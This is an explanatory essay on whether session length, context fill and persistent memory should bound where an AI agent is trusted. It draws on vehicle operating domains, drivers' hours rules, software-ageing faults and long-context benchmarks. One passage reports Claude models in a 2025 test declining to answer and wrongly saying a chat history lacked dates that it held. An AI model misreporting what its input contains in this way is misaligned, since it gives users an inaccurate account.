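# Session length, accumulated context and persistent memory as limits on where an AI agent is trusted

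## What do session length, context and memory mean, and how could they limit an agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send requests as well as write text. Companies that deploy an agent normally test it and decide which tools and data it may use before putting it to work. Suppose a company approves a coding agent after it passes a series of 20-minute tests, then leaves it running overnight on a larger job with the same model, tools and permissions. It is unclear whether the approval still covers what the agent does several hours into that job.

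By four o'clock, nothing the company approved has changed, but the agent has taken many times more actions than in any test. Its software has summarised and discarded most of the record of those actions, and the agent may be working from notes it saved weeks ago. Makers of automated vehicles already include operating conditions in their safety claims, and outside those conditions the vehicle must hand over control or reach a safe state. Safety claims for agents could similarly include conditions on running time, number of actions, accumulated text and stored memory.

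### How a session builds up

A language model takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is software called the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and the task, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the text, and passes the longer text back. A step is one cycle of reading the context, choosing an action and receiving the result. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents this loop in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. On each turn, the harness first shortens the text if space is running out. The model can then think and criticise its own plan, in two optional phases, before it acts and observes the result.

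A session is one continuous period of operation, from start to stop or reset. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, notes that one attempt at a task can span several sessions, and that one session can hold several attempts. It also criticises the literature for conflating the number of actions a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information stays available in later steps or sessions. These vary independently. An agent can work through a very long task with a short context if its harness summarises aggressively, and a system with an enormous context may still start every session with nothing retained from earlier ones.

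The context window is the maximum text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists what counts towards it: the standing instructions, every message, the definitions of the tools, the results they return, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The newer Claude models have windows of a million tokens and the others 200,000. Context fill is the share of the window in use. Earlier turns stay in the context, so fill rises with every step, and it rises faster when a tool returns a long log file than when it returns one line. Newer Claude models also keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, while most older ones drop it, so the same job can fill the window faster on one model than on another.

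When the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's interface rejects the request with an error. If a newer model reaches the limit while writing, it stops. Either event could leave an unattended agent stuck, so harnesses usually shorten the context before it reaches the limit. The main method is compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary, or cuts it, so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a system that detects when the input has passed a set number of tokens and has the model summarize the conversation so far. Later requests continue from the summary, and the system drops the messages before it. Under the default prompt, the summary should cover the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned. After compaction, the model receives only as much of the user's original request as the summary includes.

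According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, when compacting an agent's context, a developer can keep the most recent turns word for word, or replace the summarisation prompt if the default summary loses something a later turn needs. A developer can also delete old tool results by rule without summarising anything. Two agents that have been through the same number of compactions may therefore have lost different information.

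A reset goes further by ending the session and starting a new one with an empty context, with or without saved notes. Saved notes are one form of persistent memory, which is information stored outside the context window and available in later sessions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps a file of notes on commands that worked, patterns in the project and mistakes to avoid. Each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first. Bui describes how OpenDev also accumulates knowledge about a project across sessions. Its harness saves whole conversation histories too. Loading one of these would restart the session time from zero but leave the context as full as before, so restarting the program counts as a reset here only if the context starts empty.

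### Operating conditions and the operating envelope

The idea of approving a machine only under stated conditions, in this form, comes from automated driving. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes this wording from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The entry mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The specification in ISO's *Road Vehicles* covers both static and dynamic attributes, so a domain can include conditions that change during a trip.

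University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems requires a vehicle to detect when the conditions that define its domain no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, either by returning control to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition, the safe state for a system that cannot continue within its limits. According to the guidance, developers who cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions may have to define further restrictions. For the overnight agent, that would mean extending the tests or shortening the runs.

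In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD to AI systems in general. She argued that assessors cannot evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, just as aviation authorities do not certify a generic aircraft. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in a storm, so a safety claim has to specify the conditions it covers. Her baseline categories are the application, the people involved, the interfaces and other points of attack, protected characteristics and the organisation's assets. None of them covers how long the system has been running, although she invites users to add their own categories.

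"Operating envelope" is a wider term for the full set of stated bounds within which people trust an agent to act: its ODD, the actions it may take and the controls around it. Agents need this wider term because a car carries passengers between two points, while an agent with a payment tool and a database password can do many different things under the same conditions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) makes this argument and describes an agent by its level of autonomy, its ODD, its permitted and prohibited classes of action, and its controls. Usage varies. NIST, the US standards institute, reserves "operating envelope specification" for a structured description of the driving environment, and its researcher Ed Griffor says that this ["goes further"|S10] than an ODD by providing a framework for measurement.

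*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an agent's envelope by its permissions, subject areas, safety properties, regulatory rules and autonomy level. A run complies if every step satisfies these bounds, and each step gets the same check however late in the run it comes. The definition does not require a cap on steps, though a company could include one as a safety property.

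### Four quantities in one run

An agent could be limited by clock time, the number of steps it takes, how full its context is, or its persistent memory. An invented example shows how much these limits can differ. An agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens and starts its session with 20,000 already in use. Each step adds 1,500 tokens and takes 30 seconds. When the context passes 160,000 tokens, compaction cuts it back to 20,000, including the summary.

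| Point in the run | Clock time | Steps | Compactions so far | Context fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a 20-minute test | 20 min | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Just before the first compaction | 46 min 30 s | 93 | 0 | 80% |
| Well into the evening | 3 h 20 min | 400 | 4 | 28% |
| Early morning | 10 h | 1,200 | 12 | 64% |

Step 94 takes the context past 160,000 tokens and triggers the first compaction, and the cycle repeats every 94 steps. By step 400 the agent has been through four compactions and added 600,000 tokens in all, three times what the window holds. Only the last 24 steps remain in their original form, and anything that survives from the earliest steps has been summarized four times. The context window is now 28% full, so a rule based on fill would count the agent as fresh, even fresher than at the end of the 20-minute test it passed, while a rule based on steps would show that it has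 run ten times as many steps as the company tested.

Fill has another weakness as a limit. In May 2026, Anthropic's interface started compaction at 150,000 tokens by default, and the models that supported it had windows of a million tokens. At that setting compaction starts at 15% fill, so a rule that stopped the agent at 80% would hardly ever apply. A rule on fill needs, at least, a second rule on the number of compactions.

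The clock time needed for a given number of steps depends on the agent's speed. If each step took 5 seconds, the same 400 steps would take about 33 minutes, and the context would contain identical text at the end. A one-hour limit would stop the slow agent but let the fast one finish. Clock time is therefore a poor measure of the model's condition. It is a better measure of how long the work has gone unchecked and how stale the information gathered at the start has become.

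Persistent memory can survive a reset. Suppose the company ends the session at step 400 and starts another. Clock time and steps return to zero, and fill drops to 10%. But if the agent has worked on the project every night for two months, the new session still loads notes from about sixty earlier sessions. These notes barely affect fill. In Anthropic's illustration of how a Claude Code session begins, the notes take up 680 tokens, compared with 4,200 for the standing instructions. A limit on memory would have to count something other than fill, such as the number of sessions since someone last cleared or checked the store.

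### Exposure, ageing and what a restart can do

Long runs could fail more often than short ones for two reasons. The first is exposure: a longer run gives the agent more chances to fail, even if the risk at each step stays the same. To use invented numbers again, suppose that at every step the agent has a one in a thousand chance of making a serious error, such as deleting a folder it should have kept. The chance of at least one such error is about 4% in a 40-step test and about 70% over the 1,200 steps of a ten-hour night, although step 1,100 is no riskier than step 11.

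Ageing means that the risk of failure at the next step rises as the run gets longer, because of what has built up along the way. The context may have become crowded, a summary may have dropped an instruction, or a mistaken note may have led to errors in everything after it. Engineers call the chance of failure in the next step or hour, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. It stays constant under pure exposure and rises under ageing. A company that knows only that its overnight runs fail more often than its short ones cannot tell whether the cause is exposure or ageing.

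A restart can help if the risk comes from ageing, but not if it comes from pure exposure. If the night's 1,200 steps are split into thirty sessions of 40, with a reset between them, the chance of a serious error under pure exposure is still about 70%, because the number of steps hasn't changed. It may be higher if the agent needs extra steps to find its place after each reset. Under ageing, the resets can bring the risk back down to that of an early step, provided that they remove whatever had accumulated. A reset clears a crowded context, but it doesn't remove a mistaken note in persistent memory or half-edited files, which are on disk and belong to neither the context nor the memory.

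This vocabulary comes from reliability engineering, where parts wear out, and Khlaaf warns against applying such methods to AI. She argues that hardware methods assume components fail at random, while software fails systematically because of its design. Her warning has merit, because if an agent mishandles every file of a certain kind, a failure rate of one in a thousand only reflects how often such files turn up, and a fresh session will mishandle the next one too. But the distinction still holds. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a session, so if an agent does age, the cause should be in its context, its memory or its surroundings, where someone can look for it.

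A limit on any of the four quantities must also trigger a stop, a reset or a human review. A stop prevents further errors of either kind but leaves work unfinished. A reset addresses only ageing. A review can catch errors of any origin if the reviewer can recognise them. The harness will usually have to count these quantities, because Anthropic gives only two of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, an automatic running count of their remaining context.

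Human review also requires an available reviewer. Hsu and colleagues distinguish agents that hand over to a person when they cannot continue from agents that must bring themselves into a defined and tested safe state. In the example, the company's staff have gone home for the night, so unless somebody is on call, a limit that requires human review at two in the morning stops the agent until the office opens.

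## How do time limits work for automated vehicles and human drivers?

Transport regulators have long set time limits for safety, for largely unrelated reasons. A robotaxi permit may restrict a car to certain hours because of street conditions at those times. A truck driver must stop after a set number of hours because people get tired. An airline may have to switch off an aircraft's power every few months because a number in its software keeps growing. Anyone who wants to cap an agent's session has to know which of these reasons applies, because it determines whether the limit should be based on the time of day or the time since the last start, and whether restarting would help.

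### Hours that stand for light and traffic

The 2018 definition of the ODD in SAE J3016, as quoted by ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, includes "time-of-day restrictions". Time of day matters to a vehicle mainly because light and traffic change with it. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, broke the ODD down into attributes that a developer can specify, and the hour is not one of them. The attributes for light include day (above 2,000 lux), night (below 1 lux) and low ambient light in between, along with the height and direction of the sun, cloud cover and street lighting. Those for traffic include density, volume and flow rate. In principle a vehicle could measure all of these and do without a clock, but the hour is a simple substitute that anyone can check.

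BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) has since turned that specification into a guide to the international standard, ISO 34503. The published standard, ISO (2023), also puts illumination under environmental conditions. In a 2022 draft, ISO allowed manufacturers to include a duration in a boundary, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. This limits elapsed time, but it still measures a condition outside the vehicle. The published standard covers conditions inside the vehicle only in an informative annex, which sets no requirements.

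Two Californian permits set opposite time limits, which shows how little the time of day means by itself. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, let the General Motors subsidiary Cruise charge for rides without a safety driver, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In June 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued a permit for Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives the car while a person stays behind the wheel, ready to take over. Mercedes was the first company the DMV had authorised to sell or lease such vehicles to the public (California DMV, 2023). Drive Pilot could run only on highways, at up to 40 mph, and the DMV restricted it to daylight.

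CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) justified Cruise's permit partly by its "lower-traffic, overnight hours", along with a top speed of 30 mph and a service area that left out the dense downtown core. The commission worried about cars that stop in a traffic lane to let passengers in and out, which is more dangerous on a busy street. It also had very little data, since automated vehicles had covered fewer than two million miles in its pilot programmes and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of them. The quiet hours kept the risk down while nobody could quantify it. Mercedes's daylight condition presumably concerns what the car's sensors can detect, since highways still carry traffic after dark.

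The permitted hours were also set for each company's vehicles rather than for the whole city. Earlier in 2022, the same commission had issued permits for paid rides with safety drivers. According to IoT World Today's *AV companies can charge passengers for rides under limited circumstances* (2022), Cruise could operate from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 mph, while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could operate around the clock at up to 65 mph. Neither could operate in heavy fog or rain.

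### What it took to lift an hour limit

In December 2022, Cruise asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. The CPUC had already ruled, over the objections of Cruise and several of its supporters, that any change of hours would require a new passenger safety plan. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC found the new plan complete and reasonable. It noted that the DMV, which judges whether the vehicles are technically able to drive safely, had approved an operational design domain (ODD) covering the whole city day and night. It also cited Cruise's record under the first permit of five collisions, none of which caused an injury.

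San Francisco's transport agencies objected and wanted the commission to exclude downtown and the peak hours, arguing that an unplanned stop would hold up far more bus and tram passengers at rush hour than at midnight. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, callers to the emergency line had reported 92 unplanned stops by automated vehicles, most of them Cruise's. The commission's staff called these reports anecdotes. They also rejected the city's calculation that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers do, because it used only six months of driving and about 790,000 miles.

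The staff had a point that the record was too short to show that the cars were dangerous, but their own evidence was also too limited to show that the cars were safe. The five collisions came from a service that ran only at night, so they are weak evidence about rush hour. Cruise did have daytime experience, because another permit let it carry non-paying passengers without a driver at any hour. But the programme's rules set no threshold for past performance, and in practice a revised plan and another agency's approval were enough to lift the limit.

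The commission approved the expansion in August 2023. That October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, gathered evidence that fitted its limit better. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025), Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025, by day only, and announced night runs on 30 July. Aurora reports in *The road never sleeps* (2025) that since the start of 2023 its trucks had delivered more than 3,000 loads at night, over 700,000 miles, with a human operator in the cab. Its engineers also used public data to simulate collisions involving human-driven trucks on the route, varying the time of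 day, distance, speed and vehicle size to see how the system would respond. The company credits its laser sensor, which it says works in the dark and can detect objects more than 450 metres away.

This is Aurora's account of its own tests, and it does not include a failure rate, but the method makes sense. The company gathered evidence from driving at night with a person on board who could step in, and only then removed the person. A company that wanted to extend an agent's sessions from one hour to ten could likewise have someone watch the ten-hour runs first.

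Mercedes never extended Drive Pilot beyond daylight in the United States. In Germany, the authorities raised the system's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h in December 2024 after approval tests, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). But a system's operating conditions can still be so narrow that few customers want it. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class, its flagship saloon, and moved its engineers to a successor meant to work at up to 81 mph, as WardsAuto reported. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

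### What happens when the vehicle reaches its limit

A limit also needs a plan for what happens when the vehicle reaches it. Khastgir defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. A person or the automated system can bring the vehicle to that condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over to the hard shoulder. Under ISO's draft, the system can ask a person to take over instead of stopping, or it can continue in a degraded mode. The draft also describes a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain, so a change in conditions need not end the trip.

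Drive Pilot can hand over to its driver, but a driverless truck has nobody to hand over to, so it must be able to stop safely by itself. In 2025, before Aurora had validated its commercial trucks for rain, the trucks monitored the weather along the route and pulled themselves off the road when it turned bad, according to Tomorrow's World Today.

Where a vehicle stops matters as much as whether it stops. San Francisco's 92 reports were about vehicles that had stopped in traffic lanes. A stationary robotaxi may be stable and still block a tram or a fire engine until someone moves it remotely or comes to fetch it. An agent has the same problem if it stops halfway through moving a customer database, with some records in the old system and some in the new one. Its minimal risk condition would have to require the data to be consistent, and the agent may need several more steps to reach that state.

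A time limit has an advantage over fog because it comes at a known time. ISO's draft calls for forecasting an upcoming boundary early enough to act. A robotaxi that has to be off the streets at 6 a.m. can turn down a long ride at 5:50. Similarly, a harness that counts steps can detect when a session has 50 left and use them to finish the current file.

### Hours that stand for tiredness

Limits on human drivers run from the start of the shift, whatever the time of day. The US rules for drivers of goods vehicles are in part 395 of the federal motor carrier safety regulations, and the European Union's are in Regulation 561/2006. The main limits are below, with some exceptions left out.

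| Limit | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driving per day | 11 hours | 9 hours, or 10 hours up to twice a week |
| Working window | No driving after 14 hours from the start of duty | No direct equivalent; the driver must complete a daily rest within 24 hours of the last one |
| Break | 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving | 45 minutes after 4½ hours of driving |
| Daily rest | 10 consecutive hours | 11 hours, or 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests |
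| Longer totals | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days | 56 hours of driving in a week and 90 hours in two weeks |
| Longer rest | 34 hours off resets the weekly total | 45 hours a week, which the driver may sometimes cut to 24 hours |

The US rules set several limits at once. The 11-hour limit covers driving time, while the 14-hour window generally keeps running during lunch or a wait at a loading dock. A driver who has driven for only six hours may therefore have to stop because 14 hours have passed since they started work. The weekly limit addresses tiredness that one night's sleep does not clear. An agent's step count, session time and persistent memory are similarly separate, so a limit on one does not control the others.

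Both sets of rules also specify how long drivers must rest, because stopping only helps if the driver recovers. Five minutes parked after 11 hours of driving isn't enough. Although some people are dangerous after seven hours and others are fine after twelve, the limits are the same for everybody, because a roadside inspector can check a logbook but can't measure tiredness.

Aurora says its trucks "aren't subject to these rules" because they do not get tired. The law's wording partly supports this, at least in Europe, where the regulation defines a driver as a person who drives the vehicle or rides in it to be available for driving. In the United States, the Department of Transportation announced in its 2018 guidance, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, that its truck safety regulations would no longer assume that the driver is always human or that a human is on board. This is less explicit than Aurora's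 claim, but a rule based on the need for sleep has no obvious application to a truck with nobody in it. If a safety operator is in the cab, the hours limit applies again because the operator needs to sleep.

A lot of money depends on whether a truck has to stop for its driver to rest. Aurora planned to extend its route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, a trip of more than 1,000 miles and at least 15 hours of driving. A single human driver would drive for 11 hours, rest for ten and then drive the remaining four, which comes to 25½ hours with the half-hour break. Under these assumptions, a truck that drove without stopping would save about 40% of the time, somewhat less than the half that Aurora says is possible.

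Aurora also points out that 37% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night, "due to low visibility and driver fatigue". A sensor that works in the dark addresses the low visibility, and a machine that does not sleep avoids the fatigue. But neither ability shows whether the truck's software runs as well in its fifteenth hour as in its first.

### Hours that stand for accumulated state

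Software can perform worse the longer it runs, even though it doesn't tire. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the area never fired at it. In its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*, the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the system's clock.

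The Patriot's computer counted the tenths of a second since it was switched on, and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth of a second. The Patriot battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error was about 0.34 seconds.

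After first detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The auditors calculated that after 100 hours, a timing error of a third of a second put the gate 687 metres out of place. The radar found nothing there and dropped the target.

The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf, crews left it on for days. On 11 February, the project office received Israeli data showing a noticeable loss of accuracy after eight hours, and officials later worked out that the radar would miss its target after about 20 hours. On 21 February, the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have fixed the problem each time with a restart, which took about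 a minute and set the clock back to zero, but they had no set number of hours after which they had to do it.

The Boeing 787 had a similar fault, which engineers caught before it caused an accident. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive about the units that control the aircraft's generators. Each unit has a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. The FAA's figure matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 248.55 days. The aircraft has several of these units so that it can survive the loss of one. But if a crew switches them all on together, they overflow together, and the aircraft can lose all its alternating-current power, possibly in flight. The FAA ordered operators to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days, less than half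 the time the counter takes to overflow.

The Patriot got slightly worse with every tenth of a second it ran, whereas the 787's fault had no effect even at day 247, so a six-month test would not have found it. A good result at one duration therefore supports a longer run only if there is some reason to think that no sudden failure of this kind lies in between.

Engineers call this kind of decline software ageing. A typical cause is a program that fails to release memory it has finished using, which leaves less and less free. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed in *Software Rejuvenation* that operators periodically stop a program, clean up its internal state and restart it. In their model, a program starts in a clean state, later enters a state in which it is likely to fail, and crashes only from that second state. A restart returns it to the clean state and takes it offline for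 some time, but at a moment the operator chooses. Restarting is therefore worthwhile if the program really does deteriorate and a planned outage is sufficiently less harmful than a crash. It doesn't fix the bug, so the program starts to age again.

Khlaaf warns that software fails because of flaws in its design, not random wear, and this is true of both the Patriot and the 787. Every Patriot with that software lost the same fraction of a second, and every 787 had the same counter. But the danger still grew with running time, because even a completely systematic fault can take hours or months to appear.

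### Which of these a session limit resembles

The hours in a vehicle's ODD mostly reflect conditions around the vehicle, such as daylight. An agent doesn't depend on daylight, so its session limit reflects how much it has done since it started. If the overnight agent behaves differently at four in the morning than at six in the evening, the likely reason is the 1,200 steps it took in between, and it would behave the same way at noon if it had started early enough to take as many steps.

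The most important exception is when the agent's actions need a human reviewer on duty. A company could let its agent read files and draft changes at any hour, but delete records or send payments only between nine and five, when someone can check them. Resetting the agent does not satisfy this condition, because it depends on the time of day. A company may also prefer its agent to change a live database at night, when few customers are using it, for the same reason that Cruise drove at night. But reviewers are usually off duty then. Unless the company pays a reviewer to work nights, it has to choose between a mistake that affects few people at first and one that somebody notices quickly. Reviewers also get tired, so the agent's permission to act may still depend on a person's shift.

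A session limit is more like a limit on drivers' hours. Both count from a fresh start and use elapsed time or work done as a proxy for an internal condition that is hard to observe directly. Rest helps a driver recover, but ten idle hours do nothing for an agent whose context is unchanged, while a reset can clear that context in seconds. Making an agent pause overnight and resume the same session would therefore not serve the purpose of a driver's rest, unless someone used the pause to review the work.

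The Patriot and the 787 are closer to agents in mechanism, because agents also accumulate stored state: a longer context, summaries of summaries, and notes from earlier sessions. Resetting an agent leaves its persistent memory in place, however, while switching the Patriot off cleared the faulty state. ISO keeps such internal conditions out of the main body of its ODD standard, so a company that borrows the ODD for agents would have to add them itself, most naturally as part of the wider operating envelope.

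Knowing the cause of failure made it possible to calculate safe limits for the Patriot and the 787. For the Patriot, an engineer could divide the error the radar could tolerate by the drift per hour to get the longest safe run. For the 787, the FAA knew the day on which the counter would overflow and could pick an interval well short of it. An agent's context has no known drift per step, so whoever sets a session limit will have to base it on how performance changes over many long runs, as one would for tired drivers.

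## Does performance fall as the context window fills?

An agent's context has no known drift per step, but researchers have measured how well language models handle inputs of different lengths. If performance falls as the context fills, that is a form of ageing, and emptying the context should reverse it. Most models that researchers tested in 2025 got worse, often long before their windows were full. The best models of 2026 have mostly overcome this weakness on the retrieval tests their developers publish, but other recent models still have it.

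### The decline measured in 2025

In the standard test of a long context, called the needle in a haystack, a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper, showed that models used information less well when it was in the middle of an input than when it was at either end. RULER, a benchmark from the same year, added harder tasks such as tracking variables through the text. By 2025 leading models scored close to 100% on the basic test, but the question usually shared words with the hidden sentence, so a model could succeed by matching them.

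Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed that shortcut in *NOLIMA*. In one item, the hidden sentence places a character called Yuki next door to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks who has been to Helsinki. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. The researchers tested 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, at most a quarter of the advertised window, 11 models scored below half of what they had scored on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, among the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

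Most of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, so it combines two difficulties. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the question and answer fixed and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text around them. It tested 18 models at eight lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. Performance fell with length in all the experiments, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

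Text that resembled the answer lowered scores more than plain padding did. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the researchers added sentences giving a college professor's advice or the classmate's worst advice. Adding one such distractor lowered scores, adding four lowered them further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Oddly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text.

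Their most realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version, even with its reasoning mode on. Anthropic's Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chat history did not give two dates that were there. The test scores this the same as a wrong answer, but an agent that stops to ask for a date usually does less damage than one that makes it up.

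The researchers also had models copy lists of up to 10,000 words, all the same except one. The copies got worse as the lists grew. At 5,000 words, the small model Qwen3-8B produced a passage about taking a break and perhaps going to the beach. The scoring adjusts for length, so isolated slips at a constant rate would not have lowered the scores, but a single slip that derailed the rest of the copy would have.

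Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if developers put less text into a model's context. But it published its code, and its results agree with those of Modarressi and colleagues, who had no retrieval product to sell.

### Why more text can hurt

One explanation is that attention gets diluted. Each time a model produces a token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and in the standard design these weights add up to one. Suppose the token that holds the answer has 1,000 times the raw weight of any other. Among 1,000 other tokens it gets half of the total, but among 100,000 it gets about 1%. It is unclear whether this dilution causes the errors, because a trained model can give the relevant token a far bigger advantage than that. Modarressi and colleagues believe that long texts impair attention mainly when the question shares no words with the sentence that answers it.

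A second explanation is that irrelevant text competes with relevant text. Chroma established that this happens by adding distractors, which lowered scores while the question and the needle stayed the same. The report does not explain the mechanism or give a firm reason why shuffled text is easier for models.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether long inputs still reduce a model's performance when it can find everything it needs. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge and inserted essays between each problem and the final question. To check retrieval, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering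 them fell by 24.2%.

They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked two small open models from attending to the padding. The models could use only the problem and the question, as in the short version, but the two were now 30,000 tokens apart. Scores fell by 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. Neither dilution nor competition can explain this drop, because the padding received no attention.

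Du and colleagues link the remaining loss to training, where models rarely see related pieces of text so far apart and so get little practice at using them together. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on more long texts. A problem followed by 30,000 blocked tokens is also a very strange input, so some of the loss may come from the strangeness rather than the distance. For now, a shortage of long training texts and diluted attention are both only conjectured causes of the errors.

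Blank padding lowered the scores of larger commercial models much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and one point on multiple-choice questions, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. The paper's results for a Claude model are hard to trust because the results table contains the same four numbers for two different tasks.

*Lost in the Middle* and NoLiMa concern finding information, and later work suggests that this is still the larger problem. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. Its title is consistent with the work of Du and colleagues, who made retrieval as easy as possible to see what loss remained.

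### The same information over several turns

An agent rarely has all the information it needs at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, the average score was 90% when the whole instruction was given at once and 65% when it was spread over several turns.

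In one of Laban and Hayashi's problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, which suggests three hours. Only the last message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which cuts his progress to 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" must then abandon that answer. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers after new information had arrived. The models' best runs were only a little worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst runs became much wider.

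The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, which take up a tiny part of a modern context window, so fill cannot explain it. The content of the context did the harm, including the model's own mistakes. If an agent wrongly decides at step 5 that a bug is in the payment code, that mistake can still mislead it at step 15, when the window is almost empty. A new session with all the facts and none of the failed attempts should help, as long as the saved notes don't include the wrong diagnosis.

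### How the models of 2026 score

Developers now often report results on a test called MRCR v2. The model receives a long conversation with several nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the fifth of eight poems about rain. The eight-needle version is harder than finding one out-of-place sentence, because the other seven poems are distractors.

The companies that built the models produced the scores below. Anthropic's scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* and from a comparison by the website All Things How based on a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests. The trade magazine R&D World took Google's scores from the company's evaluation card. The website CodingFleet and the software developer Simon Willison reported OpenAI's.

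| Model | Shorter input | Up to one million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% | All Things How |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% | All Things How |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1,000,000 | Willison |

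The Decoder gives 76% for Opus 4.6, slightly less than the figure in the table, but the improvement is large either way. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 50 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lost fewer than four between the two longest ranges. The best of these models shows almost no decline on this test. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

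Progress has not been steady, however. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults (87.6% against 80.8%), but more than 30 points lower on MRCR at 256,000 tokens. CodingFleet attributes the drop to calibration. If that means the newer model declines to answer more often when unsure, it would match what Chroma saw in earlier Claude models. Even so, a company that replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 and kept its old limit on context length would have been relying on a measurement that no longer applied.

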